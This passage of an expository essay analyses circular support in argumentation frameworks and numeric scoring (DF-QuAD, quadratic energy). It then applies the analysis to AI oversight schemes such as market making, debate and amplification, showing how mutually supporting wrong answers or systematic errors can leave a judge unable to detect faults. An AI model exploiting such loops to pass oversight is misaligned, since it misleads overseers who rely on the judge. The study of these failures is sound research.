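Even there, a serious weakness of necessary support is that it does not require an argument to have any support. In Example 5 we accept the scanner's warning although nothing supports it. Similarly, if Alice says the patch is safe without giving a reason, and nobody attacks her claim, we accept it under Definition 7. We would reject the same claim if she gave a circular reason for it, so she would do better to say nothing about the suite.

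The weakness gets worse when debaters can attack the support arrows themselves, which Alfano and colleagues allow in a more general framework. In that framework, a loop defeats its members only if we accept every support in it. Suppose Bob successfully attacks the step from P to R by pointing out that a suite that passed everything would also pass safe patches. This breaks the loop, and R no longer depends on P or anything else. If nobody attacks R, we accept both R and P, so Alice wins the debate because Bob refuted her argument.

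An evidential system avoids both results because it treats a claim without support no better than a claim with circular support. The judge has to specify which statements need no support.

### When a claim on a loop has other support

Suppose the judge accepts T, the record of a test in which the suite rejected patches with known faults. Alice then has a good case, from T to R and from R to P, and repeating her circular argument should do no harm.

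Under Definition 7, it makes her case fail. The translation gives R the rule "R if T and P", because every supporter is needed, and P still needs R. R and P remain on a loop, so both are defeated despite the test. The result is even worse under the deductive reading, where accepting T would commit us to R. Since R is defeated, we also have to reject T, an undisputed test record, because someone else used a circular argument for the same conclusion.

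The remedy is to require only one supporter. R then has two separate rules, "R if T" and "R if P". We can derive R from T, and then P from R, without using the circular rule "R if P".

Some reasons, however, only work together. The log supports P only if the suite is reliable, and the suite's reliability supports P only if the log shows that the patch passed. *Splitting Argumentation Frameworks with Collective Attacks and Supports* (2026) uses frameworks in which a set of arguments can jointly support another argument. *On Strong and Weak Admissibility in Non-Flat Assumption-Based Argumentation* (2025) shows why this matters with an example in which nothing attacks a or b, but we cannot accept both because together they support an argument that attacks itself. A graph of Alice's case needs both joint and separate support, because the log and R support P jointly, while T and P are separate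 reasons for R.

Tang (2026), in *Higher-Order Quadripolar Argumentation Framework and Encoded Semantics*, combines necessary, deductive and evidential support in one framework. An argument there needs all its necessary supporters but only one of its evidential ones. The labels again depend only on immediate neighbours. By this definition, two arguments that give each other evidential support may both be accepted without outside evidence, provided that the support arrows themselves need none. Excluding such loops would also require the supporter to have grounds of its own.

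The table shows how these approaches treat a loop between a and b when nothing attacks either of them, and what changes when undisputed evidence also supports b.

| Approach | Loop alone | Loop with evidence for b |
|---|---|---|
| Original bipolar frameworks | Accepted | Accepted |
| Necessary support, Definition 7 | Defeated | Defeated |
| Necessary support, Tang's extensions | Accepted or undecided | Accepted or undecided |
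| Evidential support, Tang's neighbour-based labels | Accepted, rejected or undecided | Accepted |
| Evidential systems of Oren and Norman | Not accepted | Accepted |
| Abstract dialectical frameworks, stable models | Not accepted | Accepted, if b's condition is "a or the evidence" |

Only the last two rows give the answers we want from a judge in both columns.

### Finding loops and finding claims without grounds

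A standard algorithm can find all the loops in a finished debate graph by looking for strongly connected components, the largest groups of nodes in which every node can be reached from every other. One version searches the graph twice. The first search follows the support arrows as far as they go and records the order in which it finishes with each node. The second search follows the arrows backwards, taking its starting points in the reverse of that order. The new nodes it reaches from each starting point, together with that starting point, form a component.

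A component with more than one node contains a loop, and so does a single node that supports itself. Each search visits every node and arrow once, so the running time grows linearly with the size of the graph.

A different algorithm finds the claims that have grounded support. We start with the statements that the judge accepts without further reasons. We then add each claim once we have accepted a sufficient set of its supporters, and repeat until we can add nothing more. This also takes linear time if, for each set of joint supporters, we keep count of the members not yet accepted and add the claim when the count reaches zero. Any claim that is never added has no grounded support.

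In Alice's original case, we start with only the log. P needs R as well as the log, and R needs P, so we can add neither. If we start with both the log and the test record T, we can add R and then P. The loop-finding algorithm finds in both cases that P and R are on a loop, so we cannot use it to tell whether Alice's conclusion depends on that loop.

The loop-finding algorithm can also miss a bad case, because it doesn't test whether claims have grounds, which is what we care about. Suppose Alice again defends the suite by citing its careful author and then the employer's careful hiring, and stops there. Her case has no loop, but it also has no grounds if the judge has no reason to believe her about the employer. The loop-finding algorithm then finds nothing wrong, while the search for grounded support leaves all three claims unaccepted.

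When the search succeeds, it also produces a list that the judge can check. Each claim on the list rests only on earlier ones, as in Woods and Walton's cumulative systems. Polberg describes a similar requirement in Farid Nouioua's later work on necessary support, where we may accept a set of arguments only if we can order them this way.

When there are attacks, we first search for grounded support while ignoring them, and delete the claims without it, together with any attacks those claims make. We then accept the claims whose support runs entirely through unattacked claims, delete every claim that the accepted claims attack, and search again. In Example 5, suppose d and e need no support. The first search reaches d, e and f but not a, b or c. Deleting a, b and c leaves d unattacked, so we accept d and delete e. The next search no longer reaches f, so only d remains.

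The loop-finding algorithm is still useful for explaining a failure. Run on the claims left over from the search, it can show the judge that P and R have no support except each other, which is more helpful than reporting only that they lack support. Both algorithms need a graph already extracted from the transcript. The search for grounded support also needs a list of statements the judge accepts without further reasons, and if Alice can get "the suite is reliable" onto that list, she no longer needs a circular argument.

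## What a support loop does to numerical confidence

The rules so far sort claims into accepted and rejected, but judges usually have degrees of confidence. Definition 7 defeats a support loop, whereas in most numerical methods the loop adds to confidence by an amount that depends heavily on the formula.

A quantitative bipolar framework is a bipolar argumentation framework that gives each argument a base score between 0 and 1. A formula then computes each argument's final strength, which supporters raise and attackers lower. Potyka (2018), in *A Tutorial for Weighted Bipolar Argumentation with Continuous Dynamical Systems*, suggests how to choose the base scores when the arguments come from experts. The score is the share of an expert's past assessments that were right, calculated after adding a few imaginary assessments so that a short record does not produce an extreme score. If equally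 many of the imaginary assessments are right and wrong, an expert with no record gets 0.5, so a base score of 0.5 may mean only that the expert has no record.

### Two formulas

Rago, Toni and colleagues (2016) introduced DF-QuAD in *Discontinuity-free decision support with quantitative argumentation debates* to repair an older algorithm called QuAD. They explain that under QuAD, an opinion with very strong attackers and no supporters could have a strength of 0, and adding one very weak supporter could make it jump to a fairly high value.

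DF-QuAD first combines an argument's supporters into a single number, *S* = 1 − (1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂)…, where *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on are their strengths. It combines the attackers into a number *A* in the same way. Either number is 0 if there is nothing to combine. For an argument with base score *w*:

- if *S* is greater than *A*, the strength is *w* + (1 − *w*)(*S* − *A*);
- otherwise, the strength is *w* − *w*(*A* − *S*).

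Potyka's quadratic energy model adds strengths instead of multiplying them. The energy *E* of an argument is the sum of its supporters' strengths minus the sum of its attackers' strengths. The argument's final strength is *w* + (1 − *w*)*h*(*E*) − *w* *h*(−*E*), where *h*(*x*) = *x*²/(1 + *x*²) for positive *x* and 0 otherwise.

DF-QuAD and quadratic energy can give quite different results even without a loop. Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2026), in *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework*, give an example in which a claim with base score 0.5 has one attacker of strength 0.9 and two supporters of strengths 0.1 and 0.2. Under DF-QuAD, the combined attack *A* is 0.9 and the combined support *S* is 0.28, so the claim's strength falls to 0.19. Under quadratic energy, the energy *E* is −0.6 and the claim's strength falls only to 0.37.

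### Alice's loop in numbers

Alice's two claims, P ("the patch is safe") and R ("the suite is reliable"), each have a base score of 0.5. They support each other, and nothing attacks them. Their strengths are *p* and *r*.

DF-QuAD gives *p* = 0.5 + 0.5*r* and *r* = 0.5 + 0.5*p*. If we update both claims repeatedly from their base scores, their scores rise from 0.5 to 0.75, 0.875, 0.9375 and so on. Each update halves the distance to 1, and the only solution of the two equations is *p* = *r* = 1. So Alice becomes certain of both claims without any evidence for either.

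Lower base scores only delay the rise toward 1. Each update multiplies the distance to 1 by one minus the base score, so with base scores of 0.01 the claims need about 300 updates to pass 0.95. One positive base score in the loop is enough to make both claims approach 1. If both base scores are 0, the equations reduce to *p* = *r*, the numerical version of the rule "a if a". Any shared value satisfies this equation, and updating from 0 leaves both claims at 0.

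Under quadratic energy, the strengths of P and R must both satisfy *s* = 0.5 + 0.5*h*(*s*), where *h*(*s*) = *s*²/(1 + *s*²). Updating takes them from 0.5 to 0.6, 0.632 and 0.643, and they settle at about 0.648. If R supported P but P did not support R, R would stay at 0.5 and P would end at exactly 0.6, because *h*(0.5) = 0.2. Making the support mutual therefore adds less than 0.05 to P's strength.

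| Base score of both claims | DF-QuAD, one-way support | DF-QuAD, loop | Quadratic energy, one-way support | Quadratic energy, loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 1 | 0.109 | 0.111 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.600 | 0.648 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.945 | 0.947 |

The difference comes from how much of the distance between a claim's base score and 1 a supporter can close. Under DF-QuAD, a single supporter of strength *s* closes the fraction *s*, which is almost all of the distance when *s* is near 1. Under quadratic energy, it closes *s*²/(1 + *s*²), which is never more than half, so a single supporter can raise a claim with base score 0.5 to at most 0.75.

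However, this protection depends on each claim having only one supporter. Energy is a sum, so Alice can get around the limit by adding claims. If she makes three claims with base scores of 0.1, each supporting the other two, quadratic energy raises them all to about 0.69. Five such claims reach 0.94, and a debater can easily set this up with five loosely related assertions.

*Modular Semantics and Characteristics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation Graphs* (2018), by Mossakowski and Neuhaus, lists an optional property called resilience, under which an argument may have a perfect final strength only if its base score was already perfect. This property would rule out the DF-QuAD result. In *Adapting the DF-QuAD Algorithm to Bipolar Argumentation*, Rago, Čyras and Toni prove a similar-sounding result for graphs in which every base score is 0.5 and cycles are allowed. An argument reaches 1 only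 if its combined support is 1 and its combined attack is 0, so extreme values arise only where they are "somehow already present". Alice's loop can meet this condition circularly, because P may have strength 1 because R does, and R may have it because P does.

### What the loop does to Bob's objections

Suppose Bob's scanner warning has strength 0.5 and attacks P. If R supports P but P doesn't support R, the warning and the support cancel, and P stays at its base score of 0.5 under both DF-QuAD and quadratic energy. If P also supports R, DF-QuAD raises P to 0.67 and R to 0.83, and Bob needs an objection stronger than 0.75 to push P below its base score. Under quadratic energy, the loop hardly matters, since P only rises to about 0.505.

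The loop has a worse effect on claims that P supports. Alfano and colleagues point out that under DF-QuAD, an attacker of strength 1 and a supporter of strength 1 cancel exactly, regardless of any other attackers or supporters. Suppose P supports the claim that we can install the patch tonight, which has a base score of 0.5, and Bob has ten undisputed objections to that claim, each with strength 1. Without P, the claim's strength falls to 0. If P has reached strength 1 through the loop, the claim stays at 0.5, even if Bob adds more objections.

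### Whether the numbers settle

In an acyclic graph, we can score each argument after its supporters and attackers, so one pass is enough. In a cyclic graph, we have to update the scores repeatedly, and they may not converge. Potyka (2019), in *Extending Modular Semantics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation*, uses the contraction principle to guarantee convergence. If every update shrinks the distance between any two sets of scores by at least some fixed factor, there is exactly one solution, and updating converges to it from any starting point.

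For DF-QuAD, this guarantees convergence if every base score lies strictly between 0 and 1 and no argument has more than one supporter or attacker in total. Alice's loop meets both conditions, so it provably converges to 1. For quadratic energy, the corresponding limit is half a supporter or attacker per argument, which excludes every loop because each argument in a loop has at least one. But Potyka's tutorial gives a simpler argument for loops made only of supports. Strengths in such a loop can only rise and cannot pass 1, so they must converge.

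Argument strengths can fail to settle when a loop mixes support and attack. In Potyka's example, two arguments have base scores of 0.9 and 0.1, and each supports the other and attacks itself. Under DF-QuAD, the first argument's strength goes from 0.9 to 0.18, 0.96, 0.06 and 0.99, and ends up alternating between almost complete acceptance and almost complete rejection. The strengths also alternate under the quadratic energy model on this graph.

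One remedy, used by Potyka, is to divide the effect of supporters and attackers by a constant. A large enough constant restores convergence. If we halve the effects in DF-QuAD, Alice's claims settle at 0.67 instead of 1, but a claim with base score 0.5 can then never pass 0.75, even with conclusive independent evidence. Potyka calls the ability to get arbitrarily close to 0 or 1 open-mindedness, and he finds that all the guarantees then known for cyclic graphs sacrificed it.

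His other remedy is to move each strength only a small part of the way toward the formula's result at each update, instead of replacing it. As the steps shrink toward zero, this becomes a system of differential equations. The strengths in the example above then settle near 0.64 and 0.36. Potyka tested the continuous version of quadratic energy on 3,000 random graphs, many with thousands of arguments. He knew of no graph on which it failed to converge, but he had no general proof. *Convergent Semantics for Weighted Bipolar Argumentation* (Wang and Shen, 2026) still describes the theoretical behaviour of such continuous methods as largely unknown.

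Wang and Shen take a different approach, which converges on every graph. They give each argument two numbers, an acceptability that comes from its base score and supporters, and a rejectability that comes from its attackers. All three of their formulas satisfy what they call A-Strengthening, meaning that any supporter with positive acceptability raises a claim above its base score unless that score is already 1. Claims with positive base scores that support each other in a loop therefore all rise. Alice's two claims end at 0.71 under one formula and 0.82 under the other two, compared with 0.67 and 0.80 for one-way support. Convergence guarantees only that a loop has a definite score, which can still be too high.

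### Counting the same evidence twice

A similar fault can occur in belief propagation, an algorithm Judea Pearl developed in the 1980s for calculating probabilities in a network of connected claims. Each claim sends each neighbour a message summarising the evidence it has received, except for what came from that neighbour. On a tree, this gives exactly the right probabilities because each piece of evidence can reach a claim by only one route.

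In a loop, evidence for a claim can travel round and return to it. Alice's two claims and a third, that the engineers are careful, can form a ring in which each connection favours agreement over disagreement by four to one. Before any evidence arrives, each claim has a probability of 0.5. Then someone finds evidence that is three times as likely if the suite is reliable as if it is not. The correct probability that the suite is reliable is now 0.75. Belief propagation gives 0.83, because the message about the suite travels round the ring in both directions and is treated as new evidence when it returns.

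If the connections were perfect, so that the three claims had to be true or false together, the message would return at full strength. Each trip around the loop would multiply the odds by three again, giving 3, 9, 27 and so on, and the algorithm's estimate would approach 1 even though the correct probability would still be 0.75.

The mistake in DF-QuAD is cruder than this, since belief propagation would not double count with only two claims. In belief propagation, P's message to R leaves out whatever R contributed. DF-QuAD has no such exclusion. With base scores of 0.5, half of any gain in P passes to R and half of that returns to P, so P receives a quarter of its own gain again. If each of Alice's claims counted only the other's base score, both would stop at 0.75. Oren and Norman's evidential systems have a similar exclusion, because they require an argument's support to hold up without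 that argument.

Even 0.75 is too high if a base score of 0.5 expresses ignorance. Someone who knows nothing about the suite has no reason to let it raise their confidence in the patch. But both formulas treat 0.5 as a moderate amount of support, rather than as the starting point it often is in probability theory, so a supporter at 0.5 still raises the score.

### When a circular argument should raise confidence

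Some arguments that look circular do deserve to raise belief. Hahn, Oaksford and Corner made this case in *Circular Arguments, Begging the Question and the Formalization of Argument Strength* (2005), and Hahn and Oaksford developed it in *The Rationality of Informal Argumentation* (2007). They measure an argument by how much it should change the probability of its conclusion. One of their examples is the argument that electrons exist because we see certain tracks in a cloud chamber, and that such tracks are signatures of electrons. The second step already assumes that there are electrons, but the tracks are still evidence, because they would be more surprising if there were none. (Hahn and Oaksford also tested people's judgments against the account, which is a separate matter from whether it is right.)

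Tomoji Shogenji argued similarly in *Self-Dependent Justification Without Circularity* (2000) that we can often test a source using its own results, without assuming that the source is reliable. We compare how probable those results would be if the source were reliable with how probable they would be if it were not, which is ordinary Bayesian confirmation.

Alice's argument can be put in this form. Say that a reliable suite passes every safe patch and rejects every dangerous one, while a useless suite passes half of all patches at random. The judge initially gives the patch a 0.8 chance of being safe and the suite a 0.5 chance of being reliable, and treats the two as independent. Then the patch passes. There are four possibilities:

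- safe patch, reliable suite: 0.8 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.40
- safe patch, useless suite: 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.20
- dangerous patch, reliable suite: 0.2 × 0.5 × 0 = 0
- dangerous patch, useless suite: 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05

These add up to 0.65. The probability that the patch is safe rises to 0.60/0.65, or 0.92, and the probability that the suite is reliable rises to 0.40/0.65, or 0.62. The judge is right to be more confident in both claims after a single result.

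The calculation also shows that the defence is limited, because the increase comes from the log, and the judge can count the log only once. If Alice now says that the patch is even more likely to be safe because the suite has turned out to be more reliable, she is counting the same result again.

The result also depends on what the judge believed beforehand. A doubter who gives the patch a 0.3 chance of being safe should raise that to 0.56 after the pass, but should lower their confidence that the suite is reliable from 0.5 to 0.38, because by their estimate a reliable suite would probably have rejected the patch. If a useless suite passes everything, even the first judge should lower their confidence in the suite, to 0.44. So Alice's step from P to R can raise confidence in R for a judge who already thinks the patch is safe and lower it for one who doesn't. This fits the older complaint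 that a question-begging argument gives a doubter no reason to accept its premise.

Bayesian reasoning also distinguishes a loop from coherence between claims that have their own evidence. Suppose now that P and R tend to be true together, so the judge gives a probability of 0.4 to both being true, 0.4 to both being false, and 0.1 to each of the mixed cases. Each claim then has a probability of 0.5, and learning that either one is true would raise the other to 0.8. However often Alice points out this connection, both probabilities should stay at 0.5, because the judge's initial probabilities already account for it.

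Suppose someone now tests the suite on patches with known faults and gets a result that is three times as likely if the suite is reliable as if it isn't. R rises to 0.75 and P to 0.65. An independent inspection of the patch's code, with the same weight, then raises both claims to 0.85. If P and R had no connection, the same evidence would have raised each claim only to 0.75. Coherentists are right that agreement between claims can be valuable, but here it strengthens existing evidence.

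Neither scoring formula reliably distinguishes these cases. DF-QuAD gives the loop a score of 1 with or without a test. Quadratic energy gives it 0.65 when there is no evidence, which is the score P should get after the test of the suite.

### Scored graphs built with language models

These formulas are now part of systems that use language models. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) uses DF-QuAD in its main experiments, and *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (2026) uses it to evaluate summaries.

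Some of this work excludes cycles explicitly. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025), which compares language models' judgments with QuAD scores, assumes an acyclic graph. Without that assumption, QuAD would take Alice's loop to 1, as DF-QuAD does, because the two coincide for claims that have only supporters. *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness in Quantitative Argumentation Dialogues* (2026), a theoretical study of how scores change as a debate grows, also assumes acyclicity because final strengths may be undefined on cyclic graphs, and calls it "a common assumption in the literature".

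Elsewhere the restriction is less explicit. The definition in the work on parliamentary summaries lets any argument support any other, so it would allow Alice's loop. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* describes DF-QuAD as returning the final strengths of all arguments once the graph and base scores are fixed. This holds for every acyclic graph, but Potyka's alternating example shows that it fails for some cyclic ones. *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (2024), an earlier system that scores arguments for and against a claim, lets users add their own arguments. Its guarantee about these additions concerns a new argument with a single link to an existing one, which cannot create a loop.

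Restricting the graph to trees does not solve the problem, however. A language model asked to support P might offer R, then support R with a reworded P, and the reworded P with a reworded R. If the system treats each sentence as a new argument with a base score of 0.5, the result is a chain of four claims with no loop. DF-QuAD scores the chain from the bottom as 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and 0.9375, the same numbers that Alice's loop produced in its first three updates. Capping the tree's depth limits the inflation, but most of it has happened by the third level. To prevent it, the system has to recognise that the reworded claims repeat the originals, and merging them then creates a loop to score.

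## How recursive oversight can go round in circles

A scoring formula works on a graph that contains both halves of Alice's loop, but in recursive oversight, where the answer to one question depends on the answers to others, nobody may ever draw that graph. The clearest examples of the problems this can cause come from a 2020 online discussion about market making, a method related to AI debate. They use simple arithmetic to stand in for questions too hard for the judge.

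### Market making

*AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) proposes training two models together. One, the predictor, forecasts what a human judge will think about a question at the end of the process. The other, the adversary, sees the forecast and produces an argument meant to change it as much as possible. The predictor forecasts again with that argument in view, and the two models repeat these steps until the forecast stops changing. The judge then reads all the arguments and gives a final answer, which shows how accurate the forecasts were. After training, the developers discard the adversary and use the predictor to answer questions.

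Suppose the question is whether the patch is safe, and the predictor forecasts that the judge will end up assigning a probability of 0.8. The adversary mentions the security scanner's warning, and the forecast falls to 0.4. The adversary then points out that this scanner flags almost every patch, and the forecast rises to 0.85. It stays there if nothing else the adversary can say would move it. The name comes from prediction markets, where the forecast would be a price and the adversary a trader who profits by moving it.

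A stable forecast therefore means that no available argument would change the judge's mind, but the judge could still be wrong. Hubinger accepts that market making, like debate, could settle on a false answer because the judge finds bad arguments more convincing than good ones.

### The sum of N numbers

The main critic in the comments was almost certainly Rohin Shah, because the critic posted a draft summary for the Alignment Newsletter, which Shah created. He asked how a judge who can add only two numbers at a time could use market making to add up a long list. In a debate, the two sides can repeatedly halve the list, as in the prime-counting game, so a list of 1,024 numbers takes about ten steps. In market making, the judge has no reason to believe the adversary's total for half the list, so the arguments have to cover all 1,024 numbers.

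Hubinger replied that the adversary should be allowed to cite the predictor's own answers to other questions. The judge then considers only two kinds of argument. For a list with one number, the adversary may point to that number. For a longer list, it may cite the predictor's totals for the two halves and add them.

Hubinger's proof concerns a predictor that is unexploitable, meaning that no permitted argument can shift its forecasts. It runs by strong induction on the length of the list:

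- For a list of one number, any wrong answer is exploitable, because the adversary can point to the number. An unexploitable predictor must therefore be right.
- For a list of *n* numbers, assume that the predictor is right about every shorter list. Both halves are shorter, so the adversary can cite two correct totals, and the judge can check their sum. Any other answer for the whole list is exploitable, so the predictor must be right here too.

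Suppose the task is to add the numbers 3, 5, 2 and 7. If the predictor gives 18, the adversary cites the predictor's answers for the two halves of the list, 8 and 9, and the judge moves to 17. If the predictor already gives 17, the adversary has nothing to gain. One argument is enough for a list of any length.

The second step works only because each cited list is shorter than the list it supports. If the judge listened only to arguments that cite the same numbers in a different order, the adversary could challenge a predictor that gave 20 for both 3, 5, 2, 7 and 7, 2, 5, 3 no more successfully than one that gave the correct answer, 17, for both. The induction assumes correct answers only for shorter lists, so it can't rule out this error. Shah described the condition as a directed acyclic graph (DAG) of arguments, in which links run one way, no path returns to its start, and every path ends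 in something the human can check.

Hubinger later extended the method beyond addition. He thought it would let market making reach R, the class of all problems that a computer can decide. The follow-up *Weak HCH accesses EXP* gives a similar proof for amplification. The questions in that proof are about the state of a computation after a given number of steps, so the number of steps can take the place of the list's length.

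A predictor still in training can make mistakes. One commenter pointed out that the larger a question is, the more likely the predictor is to get at least one of its subquestions wrong. Repeatedly splitting a list of 1,024 numbers in two until each number is alone involves 2,047 lists, including the original. If the predictor has a 99.9% chance of being right about each list, independently, it has only a 13% chance of being right about all of them. Shah worried that the adversary would cite the predictor's wrong answers and that the judge, trusting them, would train the predictor in the wrong direction. Hubinger answered that his claim was about the limit of unlimited training data.

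Shah also doubted that training would reach an unexploitable predictor even then, because the adversary gets no reward once the forecasts are stable. He imagined a judge estimating the number of heads among many coins, who sees only the coins the adversary reveals and assumes that half the rest are heads. An adversary that reveals coins at random moves the judge's estimate by half a coin each time, so it has a reason to stay unpredictable. Hubinger replied that he wanted an adversary that optimizes only for its current step and treats the predictor as fixed, but granted that nobody yet knew how to guarantee one.

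### "8 − 5 = 2" because "2 + 5 = 8"

Shah's counterexample to the general method needs only two questions. Suppose the predictor answers that 8 − 5 is 2 and that 2 + 5 is 8. The second answer supports the first, since if 2 + 5 is 8, taking 5 away from 8 leaves 2. The first supports the second in the same way. The algebra is correct, but both answers are wrong. We have to imagine equations so long that the judge can check the rearrangement but not the equation itself.

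An adversary trying to move the forecast away from 2 finds that this argument leads back to 2, so the market is stable on these two questions. Alice's claims about the patch and the suite support each other in the same way, but she has to make them herself, in front of Bob. Here the judge accepts each of the predictor's claims as a finding, and the argument that cites a claim doesn't include the basis for it.

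Hubinger's induction can't begin, because neither question is smaller than the other. Each is about two numbers below ten.

### "100 + 100" and the last person in the chain

Amplification has no adversary, but it can fail in the same way. Shah imagined a chain of people in HCH, each with a budget that limits how much further the chain can go. The first person gets the question "What is 100 + 100?" with a budget of 3, and asks a second person for 2 × 100. The second has a budget of 2, and asks a third for 100 + 100. The third has a budget of 1, can't ask anybody, and says 150. The second person passes that answer back to the first, who reports it.

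Everyone except the last person has reasoned correctly. Each rewriting preserves the answer, and anyone who had received 200 would have passed on 200. A larger budget, which is supposed to buy a better answer, only makes the chain longer. With a budget of 301, the question changes form 300 times and the last person still has to guess. (With an even budget the last question is 2 × 100, so the result is always 150 only if people would guess 150 for that as well.)

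The third person would probably notice the problem if they could see the earlier questions along with the new one. Shah's example depends on people lower in the tree not seeing the context from higher up. He thought debate had an advantage here because its transcript shows the whole path.

The example also shows a gap in a common statement of what HCH requires. A comment, probably also by Shah, on *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* (2020) distinguishes two versions of the factored cognition hypothesis, the idea that people can answer hard questions by breaking them into easier ones. In the strong version, which HCH and amplification rely on, for any question, a human can either answer it correctly or split it into subquestions and combine their answers into the right one. The weak version says only that a suitable tree of subquestions exists and that a human can verify each step and each end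 point. This is enough for debate if the debaters are capable enough.

Read literally, the strong version allows the chain from 100 + 100 to 2 × 100 and back. Each person can split the question in a way that gives the right answer when the subanswer is right, but the splitting never has to stop. The weak version requires a tree of subquestions with end points that a human can verify. Such a tree surely exists for 100 + 100, but that doesn't help if people keep choosing a different one.

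### Several fixed points

Hubinger agreed that amplification has this problem and described it in terms of fixed points. A fixed point of HCH is a set of answers, one for each question, that stays the same when everyone works out their answer again from the others. If every question leads to smaller ones, and a person can answer the smallest unaided, there is only one such set. We can work it out by starting with the smallest questions, as in the sum of N numbers.

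The people in Shah's chain answer "100 + 100" by asking for "2 × 100", and they answer "2 × 100" by asking for "100 + 100". This only requires the two answers to be equal, so both can be 200, but both can also be 150 or any other number. A logic program would treat a claim that rests only on itself as false, but a trained model has no such default, because it always gives some answer.

Hubinger warned that whatever selects the fixed point could have a lot of power over the result. A small calculation shows how arbitrary the selection can be. Amplification trains each new model with the help of the one before, as Barnes told Filan on AXRP (2021). Suppose the first model says 150 for "100 + 100" and, correctly, 200 for "2 × 100". What happens next depends on how the developers update the two answers:

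| How the answers change | "100 + 100" | "2 × 100" |
|---|---|---|
| Both at once, all the way | alternates between 200 and 150 | alternates between 150 and 200 |
| Both at once, halfway | 175 | 175 |
| "100 + 100" first | 200 | 200 |
| "2 × 100" first | 150 | 150 |

The people reason the same way in all four rows, so the order and size of the updates determine the answer. Developers would normally choose those for reasons unrelated to arithmetic.

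If we again treat both of Alice's steps as strict, the patch example has two fixed points, one where the patch is safe and the suite is reliable, and one where neither is true. A system that starts out trusting the suite will approve the patch and then take this as confirmation that the suite is reliable.

### What might break the loop

Shah himself suggested that loops might not matter, because there are usually a great many ways to argue for the truth. The predictor that outputs 2 for 8 − 5 may also correctly output 8 for 3 + 5. The adversary can cite that answer to convince the judge that 8 − 5 is 3. The loop is stable only if the predictor also gets 3 + 5 wrong, and makes errors that block every other argument for the correct answer. Shah thought it might be extraordinarily unlikely that all these arguments would fail in the same way, but he was unsure and, like Hubinger, wanted to see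 experiments.

This argument is good if the predictor's mistakes are independent, but much weaker if they are systematic. Suppose the predictor makes every sum one too large and every difference one too small. It then gives 2 + 5 = 8 and 8 − 5 = 2, exactly as in Shah's loop, and likewise 3 + 5 = 9 and 9 − 5 = 3. Each difference is consistent with its sum, so turning a sum into a difference never exposes the error.

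Regrouping doesn't expose the error either. Asked for 2 + 5 + 1, the predictor can start with 2 + 5, get 8, and then give 10 for 8 + 1. Or it can start with 5 + 1, get 7, and then give 10 for 2 + 7. Its wrong arithmetic has the same structure as correct arithmetic, so it passes every check that only rearranges its sums and differences, however many are run. But one outside fact is enough to expose the mistake. The predictor gives 6 for 0 + 5, which a judge can reject by knowing that adding 0 leaves a number unchanged.

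Another commenter expected correct answers to spread from short lists to longer ones. Suppose the adversary has convinced the judge of a false total by subtracting from the total of a longer list. In the next round, the adversary gains by refuting its own argument. It can argue that the last number on the list is 12 and the predictor gives 143 as the total of the others, so the full total is 155. The judge should find this more convincing than a subtraction from a longer list, especially if they know that a half-trained predictor is more reliable on short lists. Once the predictor is right about lists of one number, it can become right about lists of two, and correctness will "creep up" from there.

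The same idea could repair the 8 − 5 example. The judge could accept a sum as support for a difference, but never the reverse, and could check sums by counting. Checking would then always move from differences to sums and end in counting, which the judge can do.

Hubinger also proposed sending some of the cited answers back for examination instead of trusting them all. This should catch isolated errors, since an answer that nobody can defend will sometimes be examined. It is less effective against a loop, in which wrong answers support each other. For example, someone who examines "2 + 5 = 8" would find it supported by "8 − 5 = 2".

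Finally, he believed that a human could in theory enforce a DAG for any claim that a computer can settle. A computation runs in steps, so one can support a claim about its state at any step by citing its state at an earlier step. Shah replied that no human would manage this in practice, and compared it to saying that a human could in theory write down a reward that captures everything they want. The patch example supports Shah's point. To settle the patch's safety this way, the judge would first need a program that decides whether patches are safe, and nobody has written such a program, even one too slow to run.

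### Which question is simpler?

Most questions that people want an AI system to answer have no obvious size, as a list does. The commenter who expected correctness to spread from simpler cases to harder ones conceded that the idea was much less natural outside computation, and Shah said this was his main point. He was content to rely on a DAG for simple algorithmic problems, but he thought that in general it won't be clear what the simpler case is.

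A debater could argue that "Is the suite reliable?" is a simpler question than "Is the patch safe?" because engineers can test a suite on faults they have planted themselves. A debater could also argue that it is harder, because a claim about the suite covers thousands of patches and a claim about the patch covers only one. If the rules let Alice decide, she will call the suite question simpler whenever she needs to cite the suite. In a debate about the suite itself, a debater in her position will say the opposite.

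A judge could avoid the argument by ordering questions by date and letting each finding cite only earlier ones. Woods and Walton's cumulative systems work like this. The suite's reliability could then rest on last year's patches but not on the patch it has just passed, so the reasoning could not be circular. But later discoveries often bear on earlier findings, and the judge would have to reopen those findings under new dates. The rule also doesn't help the judge tell whether the earliest findings were any good.

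Ruling out loops isn't enough, because a DAG can still go on forever if people can always think of a new question, as when Alice appeals to the careful author and then to the careful employer. One participant in the discussion was more worried about such infinite trees than about loops. If each question is about a shorter list than the one before, neither can occur, because a whole number can't keep shrinking forever. Outside arithmetic, a substitute for length would also have to rule out both, and the judge would have to be able to answer the questions at the bottom.

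### Training a model to agree with itself

Some training methods drop the human judge and reward a model for giving answers that fit together. Internal coherence maximisation, for example, has a language model search for mutually consistent labels and then learn from them. Such methods are appealing when no human knows the right answers, but they face the problem of multiple fixed points because any mutually consistent set of answers is a fixed point.

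If the judge in Hubinger's sum can check that the total for a list equals the totals for its two halves added together, but can't look at any single number, a model can assign any value to each number and still pass by adding correctly. If it assigns 4 to every number, it will give 16 for the list 3, 5, 2, 7, and 8 for each half, and no comparison between its answers will reveal a fault. The model that makes every sum one too large would likewise pass a test of consistency between sums and differences. Adding more lists to the test doesn't help, because these models are consistent about all of them.

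More varied checks would exclude some false solutions. A rule that 0 + 5 must be 5 excludes the second model, but it supplies a correct answer from outside. A rule that relates two of the model's answers can only require them to agree or differ in a certain way.

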